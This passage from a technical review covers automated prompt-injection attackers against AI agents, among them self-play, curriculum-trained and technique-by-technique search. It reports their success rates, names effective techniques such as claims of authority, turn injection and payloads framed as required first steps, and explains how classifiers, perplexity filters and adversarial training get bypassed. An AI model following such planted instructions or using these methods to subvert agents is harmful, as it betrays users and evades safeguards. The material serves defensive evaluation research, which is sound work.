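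They then let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 in their copy of the competition, with full use of its tools. Under 4% of its attempts succeeded. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, because OpenAI describes that one as a share of scenarios and this one as an average over attempts.

OpenAI reports that Sol fails even less often on direct injections from GPT-Red, at 0.05%. On a set of forged-reasoning attacks, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI found no loss of general capability or increase in refusals of legitimate requests that could explain the gains.

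GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red's low success rate against it is partly the intended result of that training. Attacks from other sources are a better test of whether the training data was broad enough. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the competition (one apparent success was a grading error), but these attacks were written for older models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that replayed attacks from the competition also succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own attacker, a team of AI agents that share notes and revise one another's attempts, could still break models that had seemed robust. They did not test GPT-5.6, but every model they did test became less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

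A smaller experiment isolated the effect of training the attacker. Defenders trained through self-play became more robust to held-out direct injections, and did so faster, than defenders trained against an attacker that did not learn, even when that attacker could test its drafts. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of stronger attacks from that of more varied ones.

### Climbing the Hill

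In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also train one attacker against several models, but one model at a time. They wanted to solve a problem that remained after PISmith, which some of the same researchers built. PISmith's attacker had no successes to learn from when it was trained against the strongest models.

If each injection in a group of *K* has a probability *s* of success, the chance of the mixed results that the attacker needs in order to learn is

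1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ

If the attacker succeeds 2% of the time, about 18% of groups of ten injections are useful for training, compared with 1% of groups if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Yin and colleagues therefore train the attacker on a sequence of increasingly robust models, and move to a new one only if the current attacker occasionally succeeds against it. They train the same 4-billion-parameter attacker with the PISmith algorithm throughout.

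The sequence that worked was GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers trained the attacker on one part of AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks, and tested it on the whole benchmark. In the figures below, a case counts as broken if any of ten attempts succeeded.

| Training sequence | Success on Luna | Success on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Target model only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
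| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The choice of intermediate models was crucial. After training against GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After training against Luna as well, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough for training to continue.

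The finished attacker also worked on models that it had never trained against:

| Model | Success with one attempt | With ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (source) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, an injection defence | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
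| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |

Before training, the same attacker had failed almost completely on the first six of these unseen models. These results are much broader evidence of transfer than OpenAI provides, because the models come from several developers. Similarly, *MJ* (2026) reports that a jailbreak attacker trained on a more resistant model did well against most other targets.

Unlike GPT-Red, this attacker receives no information about the model it is attacking. Its input contains only the user's task, the payload and the place for the injection, so it draws its attacks from the same distribution for every target. The two kinds of transfer are therefore almost the same here. The single-attempt figures measure how often a typical attack from this distribution works on each model.

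The attacker is also a useful starting point for further training. When Yin and colleagues continued training it against Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate with ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The new attacker reached 73.9% on Muse Spark 1.3, a successor it had not trained against, compared with 22.0% for the original attacker.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures for indirect injection from an August update. Averaged over attempts, the success rates were 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Yin and colleagues' attacker did much better, succeeding on 18.3% of single attempts against Terra and 69.6% against Luna. The tests used different tasks and payloads, so the gap doesn't measure how much OpenAI's testing missed. Reasoning effort doesn't explain the gap for Terra, where the success rate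 was still 17.6% at the high setting. The most likely explanation is that a new attacker, trained directly on these models, found weaknesses that remained after training on GPT-Red's attacks.

Yin and colleagues do not measure diversity, but they print what the attacker wrote for one test case after each stage. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini ordered the agent to cancel the user's task. The one trained on GPT-5-nano kept the task and presented the payload as a required first step. The attackers from the next two stages used the same idea with fewer threats, and the last one also used fewer words. At least in this case, the later stages refined one technique and did not add others.

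Damianakis and Psounis found the same repetition on a larger scale when they ran the finished attacker on another benchmark, where over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. The gain from extra attempts is also small. With a success rate of 18.3% per attempt on Terra, the attacker would break 87% of cases within ten attempts if the attempts were independent, but it broke only 45.0%. This could be because some cases are harder than others, or because the attacker keeps trying the same approach.

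Training on several models therefore had nearly opposite effects in the two projects. GPT-Red could study each defender, and its developers report varied attacks that did not reliably transfer. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* had to write for a model it couldn't see, and it settled on one technique that works on many models. Neither project tested an attacker rewarded for both variety and transfer. Such a reward would count a success only if the unchanged attack also worked on other models and used a technique that earlier successes had not.

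## Searching technique by technique

A search that keeps only its most successful attack discards techniques that do worse, even ones that work fairly often. Diversity rewards and training against many models both counter this by changing what an attacker learns. A search can also reserve a place for each technique, so that each attack is compared only with others that use the same technique.

### One cell per kind of attack

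This is the idea behind quality-diversity search. It keeps an archive, a grid with one cell for each kind of solution, and tries to fill every cell with the best example it can find. *RainbowPlus* (2025) sets out the steps of MAP-Elites, a simple version that Mouret and Clune published in 2015:

1. Generate some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its features.
2. Pick a solution from the archive at random and alter it to make a new one, *x*′.
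3. Measure the quality of the new solution, *f*(*x*′), and determine which cell it belongs to.
4. Store it if that cell is empty or holds a solution of lower quality. Otherwise discard it. Then return to step 2.

Suppose an archive of triggers has three cells, one for each technique: imitating the user, pretending the task is complete, and setting up a game. The best triggers in these cells succeed 80%, 30% and 10% of the time, respectively. The program then finds a trigger that pretends the task is complete and succeeds 40% of the time. A search for the single best trigger would discard it, because 40% is less than 80%. MAP-Elites stores it in place of the 30% trigger. This takes more effort, since two thirds of the program's changes start from triggers weaker than the best one.

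*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) was the first well-known use of this method in red teaming. Its archive holds jailbreak prompts, sorted by features such as the category of harm and the style of attack. One language model rewrites prompts, a second is the target, and a third judges the target's responses. Plain MAP-Elites alters a solution and then checks which cell it belongs in, but each round of Rainbow Teaming starts by picking a prompt from the archive and a cell for the new prompt to fill (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). The reasoning is that a prompt that works for one kind of harm may need only small changes to work for another.

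Technique coverage in such a grid corresponds to the number of styles with at least one success, not the number of filled cells. With ten categories of harm and ten styles, a single style that works for every category fills ten cells but counts as only one technique.

If the cells are techniques, though, an archive comes close to answering the question about sets of triggers. The quality of a trigger *t* could be its lowest success rate on a group of models:

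*f*(*t*) = minₘ ASR(*t*, *m*)

Every cell with a quality of at least τ would then hold a trigger that reaches the threshold on all of those models, and each of these triggers would use a different technique. Measuring transfer would still require held-out models.

### How AUTOPI searches

AUTOPI applies the same principle to prompt injection, using the 132 sub-techniques in PIATLAS as its cells. It writes an attack for each cell from the sub-technique's definition, whereas Rainbow Teaming adapts a successful attack from one cell to fit another. It also searches separately for each scenario, which combines a user's task with a payload.

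The search needs no training. One language model, the generator, writes the injections, and the same model also acts as a judge. For each scenario, the search has three phases:

1. It tries a fixed starting attack.
2. In the sweep, the generator writes one short injection for each sub-technique, using the definition and, usually, an example.
3. The judge reads the record of each failed attempt and gives a reason for the failure. The generator then writes up to three variants that use the same sub-technique.

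This allows 1 + 132 + (132 × 3) = 529 attempts per scenario. The judge only diagnoses the failure and leaves the fix to the generator, which is told to keep to the sub-technique. Without that instruction, the refinements might all drift towards whatever usually works.

In a second mode, AUTOPI skips the sweep and spends every attempt after the first on rewriting the starting attack. This makes sense if the starting attack is strong. Damianakis and Psounis started with a template from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents for banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. The template presents the payload as an important note that the agent should deal with before continuing its task.

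In both modes the attacker knows the user's task and, after each attempt, sees the agent's actions and visible replies. Few real attackers would have this much information or could fail hundreds of times unnoticed. Damianakis and Psounis chose these conditions to expose as many weaknesses as possible, so the success rates are not estimates of the risk in ordinary use.

### Success and coverage with the same number of attempts

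The main test used 949 AgentDojo scenarios and Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that also served as generator and judge. A scenario counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

| Search | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting template alone | 1 | 10.4% | 5 of 34 |
| Sweep without refinement | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| Sweep with refinement | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
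| Rewriting the starting template | 529 | 67.0% | 20 |
| Both modes, in two runs | up to 1,130 | 70.6% | 32 |

With 529 attempts, rewriting the template broke over 50% more scenarios than the sweep, but its successes covered 20 techniques, 11 fewer than the sweep's. About 99% of the rewrites' successes kept at least one of the template's own techniques. All 20 techniques had appeared by the 100th attempt, and later attempts only broke more scenarios. The sweep had found 24 techniques by its 100th attempt and kept finding more.

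The sweep probably underestimates coverage, because AUTOPI stops working on a scenario after the first success. A technique that comes late in the order is never tried on scenarios that an earlier one has already broken. Damianakis and Psounis put the techniques they thought most promising first and most forms of obfuscation near the end.

Together, the two runs broke 70.6% of scenarios with 32 techniques. The sweep added 12 techniques to those the rewriting mode had found, but it raised the final success rate by only 2.4 percentage points, from 68.2%, and more than doubled the computation. A tester with enough compute for both runs doesn't have to choose between success and coverage, but nobody has yet tested how best to divide a smaller budget between the two.

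The two modes also differ in how many sub-techniques each injection combines. The AgentDojo template contains five, while an injection from the sweep contains 2.1 on average, because the generator targets one at a time. Some of the template's advantage may come from the combination. A sweep could try combinations too, but there are 8,646 pairs of sub-techniques and 374,660 sets of three. Until someone tests at least a selection of these, it is unclear how much success a search loses by exploring and how much by targeting one sub-technique at a time.

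Some of the sweep's coverage rests on very few successful injections. Only 16 of the roughly 400 successes used scenario framing, but those 16 covered all four techniques in that class. Each injection was also written for a single scenario. The results therefore show that 31 techniques can work on this model, but not that 31 triggers would each reach a useful success rate across many prompts and payloads.

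### Rival attackers

Damianakis and Psounis compared AUTOPI with three other attackers. One is the finished attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, which was trained on a series of increasingly robust models. Another, PIMiner, builds a library of strategies before the attack and then draws on it. The third, AutoDojo, needs no prior training and uses a language model to improve injections repeatedly. It doesn't support AgentDojo's office suite, which is the hardest suite and contains 560 of the 949 scenarios.

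A PIMiner attempt takes about 24 times as much computation as an AUTOPI attempt, so the researchers gave the attackers equal computation rather than equal attempts, except for AutoDojo, which had about three times as much. The computation AUTOPI used for 529 attempts was enough for 32 by PIMiner and 41 by the *Climbing the Hill* attacker, counting a share of the latter's training. The technique counts come from longer runs, which favours AUTOPI's rivals. The last column gives the expected number of techniques in a random sample of 98 successes from each attacker.

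| Attacker | Broken, all scenarios | Broken, without the office suite | Techniques | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, sweep with refinement | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AUTOPI, rewriting the template | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 | 20.4 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | not supported | 62.2% | 21 | 18.9 |

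The sweep covers the most techniques in both columns, but its lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5 when the two have the same number of successes. The rivals' injections combine more techniques, which helps them in small samples. On scenarios that the starting template could not break, the sweep's lead is larger, at 26.0 techniques to 20.8 in samples of 132.

Embedding distances gave a less clear result. Across all scenarios, the sweep and PIMiner were about equal with one embedding model, and PIMiner was ahead with another. On the scenarios that the template could not break, the sweep was ahead with both models.

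Attackers that succeeded more often did not always cover fewer techniques. The *Climbing the Hill* attacker broke more scenarios than AUTOPI's rewriting mode and also covered slightly more techniques. PIMiner broke many more scenarios than the sweep and came close to its coverage in samples of equal size. The trade-off between AUTOPI's two modes therefore reflects two ways to use a budget, and a better attacker can improve on one of these modes in both success and coverage.

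The rivals relied heavily on a few techniques. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes, and five techniques each appeared in at least 76% of AutoDojo's. No technique appeared in more than 72% of the sweep's. But the three rivals' most common techniques were not all the same, and together the rivals covered 28 techniques. Pooling attacks from several attackers that each seek only success may therefore be another way to get a varied set, as pooling separate runs of RL-Hammer would be.

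Comparing methods at equal computation suits a tester with a limited budget, but it is less relevant to an attacker who can try only once. On the first attempt, the *Climbing the Hill* attacker broke 42.6% of scenarios and PIMiner 31.9%, compared with 10.4% for AUTOPI's starting template. PIMiner had an additional advantage because it had built its library on AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

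### Few successes against Claude Haiku 5.5

Every attacker failed most of the time against Claude Haiku 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic. Damianakis and Psounis used 97 scenarios, and AutoDojo could run 57 of them.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques | Classes of technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting template alone | 4 of 97 | 5 | 3 of 6 |
| AUTOPI, sweep with refinement | 6 of 97 | 9 | 5 |
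| AUTOPI, rewriting the template | 6 of 97 | 5 | 3 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 5 of 97 | 7 | 4 |
| PIMiner | 5 of 97 | 4 | 2 |
| AutoDojo | 4 of 57 | 1 | 1 |

Damianakis and Psounis describe this as 20% to 50% higher success than the rivals, and 25% to 400% higher coverage of the six classes. The success figures reflect a difference of only one or two scenarios, which could easily be chance. The template alone broke four scenarios, and another 528 attempts on each of the rest broke only two more. The coverage figures have the same weakness, since a single injection that combines several techniques can change the ranking. These results are better evidence that Haiku 5.5 is resistant than that the attackers differ.

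### Strong starts and handwritten starts

AUTOPI's two modes resemble the two starting points in Neural Exec. In both studies, a search that began from a known attack stayed close to it.

In Neural Exec, the handwritten start made triggers slightly less effective on the source model than a random start did, but in AUTOPI, the strong start broke far more scenarios than the sweep. One reason may be that gradient search can build an effective trigger from random tokens through many small changes, whereas the sweep allows each idea only four attempts.

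Neural Exec used random tokens for the searches that didn't start from the known attack, while AUTOPI's sweep starts from 132 descriptions of known attacks. The sweep is closer to running a search from each of many handwritten triggers, which Pasquini and colleagues did not do. Its results suggest that triggers found this way can be diverse in technique, though still predictable.

A strong starting template also has to suit the setting. Damianakis and Psounis reused the AgentDojo template on 41 scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, and it broke none of them. Rewriting the template broke 12 scenarios and the sweep broke 14, with 529 attempts each. The sweep also covered slightly more techniques in samples of eight successes, 8.8 versus 7.4. Both gaps are too small to prove much, but the rewriting mode no longer had its large advantage in success.

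Handwritten starting points mattered in Neural Exec mainly because they seemed to improve transfer. AUTOPI compares its modes only by their success on the model under attack, so it has no comparable result on transfer.

### Combining exploration and refinement

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores and refines in the same run. It first maps how planted text could influence an agent, from the places where an attacker can write, through the tools that read them, to the actions the agent can take. Two language-model components then propose tests. One looks for new vulnerabilities, and the other tries to confirm known ones and extend them to new situations. Each component proposes up to eight tests per round for eight rounds, and the results update the map.

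The researchers tested each component alone on AgentDojo, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the target:

| Search | Tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking success only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The two components together did best on both measures, perhaps because exploration finds new ideas that the success-seeking component can turn into reliable attacks. But when the success-seeking component worked alone, it could use only the ideas from the initial analysis of the agent, so it was bound to find less variety. The combined search may also have run more tests, because both components contributed proposals.

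These figures are not directly comparable with AUTOPI's, because ASPIRE's success rate is the share of individual tests that succeed, not the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. ASPIRE also chooses the harmful outcome and writes the user's request, so it can look for combinations that work. Attackers restricted to the benchmark's own tasks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases on the same model.

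The two systems also count different kinds of variety. A distinct vulnerability in ASPIRE is a new combination of outcome, injection method and the place where the text was planted. If one method makes an agent send an unauthorised email when the text is planted in a calendar entry, and again when it is planted in a web page, that counts as two vulnerabilities. The 81 vulnerabilities could therefore involve far fewer than 81 techniques. He, Mitra and colleagues also measured how evenly the successes were spread across methods and outcomes. The score for methods was between 0.77 and 0.79 out of 1 with all four attacker models. The score for outcomes varied much more, from 0.59 with the smallest Gemini model to 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In this system, using a weaker attacker model mainly narrowed the range of harms, while the methods stayed about as varied.

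Google also directs its red teaming towards new techniques. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is the safety and security report for one of Google's Gemini 4 models. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards its automated attacker for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate a model, not for new wordings. They add that Google does not publish its list of techniques or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't compare its attacker with AUTOPI or the others.

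One result they cite from Google suggests that searching by technique can also raise success. An adaptive attacker that was free to choose its approach broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, the rate rose to 64%. The unrestricted attacker could use turn injection too, so if the two were otherwise alike, it must have spent too few attempts on the technique that worked best. A developer who relied on the unrestricted attacker would have reported that attacks fail in 60% of scenarios, when turn injection alone could reduce that to 36%.

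A search could try each technique and then concentrate on the most promising one. AUTOPI instead gives every failed injection the same three refinements, whichever techniques have worked in other scenarios, and doesn't use its successes to guide later attempts. Damianakis and Psounis suggest showing the generator some earlier successes from every class, which might raise the success rate without narrowing the search, but they have not tested this.

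### No replay on a second model

Damianakis and Psounis don't report testing whether AUTOPI injections that worked on Qwen3.6-35B also work on other models. Their tests on Claude Haiku 5.5 were new searches, with injections written for that model's scenarios and refined using its responses. Like OpenAI's tests of GPT-Red in new settings, these tests show how well the attacker transfers, but not whether its injections do.

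The starting template was the only attack that ran unchanged on both Qwen3.6-35B and Haiku 5.5. It broke 10.4% of scenarios on Qwen and 4.1% on Haiku, where the sample was much smaller. But the template came from the benchmark, not the search.

The researchers took one successful injection for each of 351 broken scenarios and replayed it once on the same model with each of three defences added around it. Between 2.6% and 8.3% succeeded again. This tests whether the attacks survive a change in the surrounding software, but not whether they would work on another model.

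AUTOPI's injections might transfer to other models because they are written in readable text and often use general cues, such as a false source or a claim of authority, which may exploit weaknesses that models share. But each injection had to work only once, on one model and in one scenario, so it may not work elsewhere. Damianakis and Psounis have released the injections with their technique labels, so a tester could, with fairly little work, replay them on several other models and count the techniques that still succeed. This would measure transfer and diversity on the same set of attacks.

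ASPIRE saves lessons about the search rather than specific attacks because, according to He, Mitra and colleagues, such attacks often transfer poorly from one agent to another. The lessons include when to plant text somewhere else or abandon a route that keeps failing. With lessons from earlier runs, its success rate rose by about seven percentage points on average on each of two benchmarks.

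## What diverse and transferable triggers mean for defences

Most defences against prompt injection try to stop the trigger from working, and each relies on triggers having a certain property. A list of known patterns works if new triggers resemble old ones, and a perplexity filter works if triggers look odd. Changing a model's internals helps if attacks depend on the original internals. Adversarial training helps if future attacks resemble the training attacks. An attacker with a diverse set of transferable triggers can search it for one that lacks the property a defence relies on.

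### Known patterns

The simplest filter searches incoming text for phrases from past attacks. It misses reworded triggers, and it flags harmless text that quotes the phrases, as happened in Google's search of public websites.

Many filters therefore use a classifier trained on harmless text and known injections, which can recognise some rewordings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these filters with a search in which a language model repeatedly revises a trigger, with access to the classifier's confidence score. The search got a trigger past both the classifier and the model behind it in more than 90% of attempts for Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% for PIGuard.

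Many of the successful triggers read like ordinary office messages. Nasr and colleagues argue that the classifiers, which already raised more false alarms than other defences, could not catch these triggers without raising many more. False alarms matter because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages, ten of which contain injections. A classifier that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would raise nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones.

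### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects text that is very unpredictable under a language model. It needs no examples of past attacks, but it works only on triggers that look strange. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested one against jailbreak suffixes, using 100 harmful requests per model. The table gives success rates without and with the filter for three of the attacks tested. AutoDAN produces readable text, and JSAA searches without gradients.

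| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% → 4% | 7% → 3% | 71% → 9% |
| AutoDAN | 61% → 61% | 29% → 29% | 49% → 49% |
| JSAA | 94% → 94% | 85% → 85% | 77% → 77% |

The filter stopped 85% of the successful GCG attacks and none of the others. A stricter threshold might catch some readable attacks, but it would also reject harmless text that is equally unpredictable. Li and colleagues' readable injections were far more predictable than GCG's strings, so a filter could reject all the strings and still miss the injections.

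Du and colleagues also tested guard models, which classify requests or answers as harmful or harmless. One of them, WildGuard, cut the average success rate of five attacks from 53% to 0.4% when it checked prompts before the model answered. A harmful request remains harmful whatever suffix follows it, so diverse suffixes are less of a problem for guard models. But the result may not carry over to prompt injection. A request to forward an email is harmless if it comes from the user, so a guard model would have to identify where the request came from.

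### Changing the model's internals

If a trigger depends on details of its source model, a defender can try to change those details. Snare does this by adding a small set of trained parameters to the model. These parameters are meant to make suffix searches either fail or produce suffixes that are easy to recognise.

Du and colleagues first choose 100 rare tokens as traps. They then take a harmful request with a random suffix and make a second version with a trap token in the suffix. Two of the four training terms that create the traps are

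max( 0, *L*(trap) − *L*(plain) + *γ* )  and  max( 0, *η* − *L*(trap) )

where *L* is the attacker's loss, which falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. The first term is zero only if the trap version's loss is at least *γ* below the plain version's, so a search should prefer trap tokens. The second is zero only if the trap version's loss is at least *η*, so the harmful answer should remain unlikely.

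For example, if the plain suffix has a loss of 2.5, *γ* is 0.5 and *η* is 1.5, training pushes the trap version's loss to between 1.5 and 2.0. The search counts this as an improvement, but the probability of the harmful answer is still only 14–22%. The other two terms make the gradient point towards trap tokens and encourage harmless replies that don't look like refusals, which some search programs wrongly count as successes.

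Across five attacks and three models, Snare reduced the average success rate from 53% to 8.3%. Du and colleagues emphasise a lower figure, 1.0%, which excludes successes that a check for trap tokens can detect. The check detected 109 of 124 successes, including all 91 from one attack but only 18 of the 33 from the other four. It also wrongly flagged 0.23% of harmless texts on Qwen and Llama, and 4.95% on Vicuna.

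In a separate transfer test, suffixes optimised on the original models never worked on the adapted versions, but a Neural Exec trigger made for Mistral-7B still worked on five fine-tuned versions of that model. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model a new task and may barely affect its response to triggers, whereas Snare trains that response directly. The two results are not fully comparable, because the suffixes were jailbreaks and the Neural Exec trigger was a prompt injection.

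A control experiment supports this explanation. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to refuse the same harmful requests, using the same training schedule. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 29% to 14% on Llama and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna, but stayed at about 61% on Qwen. With Snare, AutoDAN succeeded undetected at most 1% of the time on each model.

Attacks that depend less on the details of one model are harder to stop this way. On Qwen, Snare cut the success rate from 56% to 21% for DrAttack, which disguises a request by splitting it up and rebuilding it. The rate for PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request, fell only from 14% to 10%. But the rate for handwritten jailbreaks fell from 49% to zero, so readable attacks don't always work against it. The defence in AnchorRep had a similar gap. It blocked transferred suffixes but left an attacker that writes prose as successful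 as before.

An attacker can also search on the adapted model. GCG still failed on Qwen when it avoided every trap token and ran for 4,000 steps. But GCG succeeded only 28% of the time on the undefended Qwen, compared with 94% for JSAA, so adapting JSAA to the defence would be a harder test. In the ordinary test, only 20% of GCG's suffixes contained a trap token. Most of its searches failed without ending in a trap, so the traps may explain less of the protection than their design suggests.

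### Adversarial training on too few techniques

*TRACER* (2026) shows how protection can weaken as attacks become less similar to the training data. It trains a model that answers questions from retrieved documents.

| Attacks used in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 65.5% | 6.1% |
| New paraphrases | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Attacks aimed at the defence | 70.0% | 23.8% |

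The training helped against all of these attacks, but almost four times as many attacks succeeded when they targeted the defence as when they used the original templates. The templates and paraphrases also belonged to the same three attack families as the training data, so those two rows are weak evidence of how well the training would work against an entirely new technique.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), who later built PIPETTE, trained Qwen3-4B on fixed templates and on injections from RL-Hammer. They then tested attacks from outside the training data. RL-Hammer's injections clustered on two templates, and the success rate of one unseen attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis cite this experiment as evidence that narrow training can backfire.

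The 25.7% appears to be the rate for the undefended model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding RL-Hammer's injections. The five-point rise could also be chance, even with 420 test cases behind each figure. Across all the unseen fixed attacks, average success fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training helped overall, but not against every attack family.

There is still good reason to expect that more data can leave a model less robust. Training reduces the average error over all examples, so the most common kinds of example have the most influence. Suppose a training set contains 100 injections for each of five techniques, and a developer adds 2,000 more of the first. The other four techniques then fall from 80% of the data to 16%. A model that learns to ignore text with the first technique's typical wording will get most of the examples right, so training does less to teach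 it the general rule that outside text carries no authority. It may even learn to treat text without that wording as safe, which would make it more vulnerable to other techniques than it was before training.

Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic encountered a related problem when it trained a model to recognise injections in tool results. The training made early versions of the model more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in. The gap here was in where the injections appeared, but the cause was similar. Damianakis and Psounis also cite jailbreak research in which covering more techniques in a training set of the same size improved robustness to unseen attacks. This fits the finding in PIPETTE that the attacker with the higher success rate did not produce clearly better training data.

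He and colleagues tested whether rewarding an attacker for new techniques would help train better defenders. They divided the attacker's training into phases of 50 steps and trained a new defender on the injections from each phase. With the reward, the success rate of an unseen attack fell from 50% against the first phase's defender to 20% against the last phase's. Without the reward, it rose from 20% to 25%. The trends favour the reward, but the final rates differ by only five percentage points, and the run with the reward started at a much higher rate.

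### Checking actions against the user's task

The complete system, ReTA, combines this reward with a defence that depends less on recognising triggers. Before each action, the model must reason about whether the action follows from the user's request. An attacker can reword an injection indefinitely but can't change what the user asked for. If the user wants a summary of a web page, deleting a file doesn't follow from that request, whatever justification the page contains.

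Adding this reasoning to ordinary supervised training reduced the success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, and that of a genetic search from 40.0% to 27.5%. The model trained with the reasoning completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 49.5% for the model trained without it and 61.9% for the undefended model. With reinforcement learning added, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time on each of two models.

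The check works less well when the user's request tells the agent to follow outside text. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, almost any action in the email follows from the request. The model also reads the injection before it reasons, so an attacker can try to influence the check.

### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can be very misleading. Meta-SecAlign is the injection-resistant model that several of the attacks described earlier targeted. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96% in the same setting.

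The tests covered 12 published defences, using gradient search, reinforcement learning, a genetic search or human attackers. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt to make the user's task clearer. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while the genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

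Keeping a defence secret offered little protection. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this defence, because some of its triggers happened to work only in the first run. With full information, it succeeded 95% of the time.

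Automated attacks also missed weaknesses that people found. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues set no strict limit on computing power and chose a promising attack for each defence. Their results therefore show that the defences can be broken, but not how often ordinary attackers would succeed.

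A test can overstate robustness even if its attacks adapt, because they may all use the same few techniques. Damianakis and Psounis express this as an inequality. Let *R*_*c* be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacker restricted to a class of techniques *c*. If a test covers only some classes, *S*, out of all the classes, *C*, then

min over *S* of *R*_*c* ≥ min over *C* of *R*_*c*

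A test measures a model's true robustness only if it includes the class of attack that the model resists least. For example, if a model withstands 95% of attacks that claim authority but only 40% of those that fake a tool's output, a test without fake tool outputs will miss the more serious weakness.

A defence can also lower the attack success rate while leaving most vulnerabilities in place. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE on three defences, in which MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, PIGuard 12.5% and Spotlighting 7.3%. PIGuard lowered the success rate the most, but none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once.

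A fixed attack set is still useful for catching known weaknesses that return after an update. It can prove that a defence fails, but if few of its attacks succeed, that is only weak evidence that the defence will withstand an attacker who can write new triggers. Anthropic warns in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

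### Results from system cards

Developers now publish test results against attackers that adapt, but they count successes in different ways. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from the June card for Claude Fable 5. TechRepublic covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three developers have since released newer models.

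| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6, indirect injection | average over attempts | 2.94–3.77% |
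| Gemini 3.8 Flash, any technique | 150 per scenario | 40% of scenarios |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, one technique | 150 per scenario | 64% of scenarios |

Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks depended heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. The model resisted every attack on its coding tasks, but when the model was operating a screen, an attacker with 200 attempts usually succeeded. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.6 on coding, perhaps because the later test used stronger attacks.

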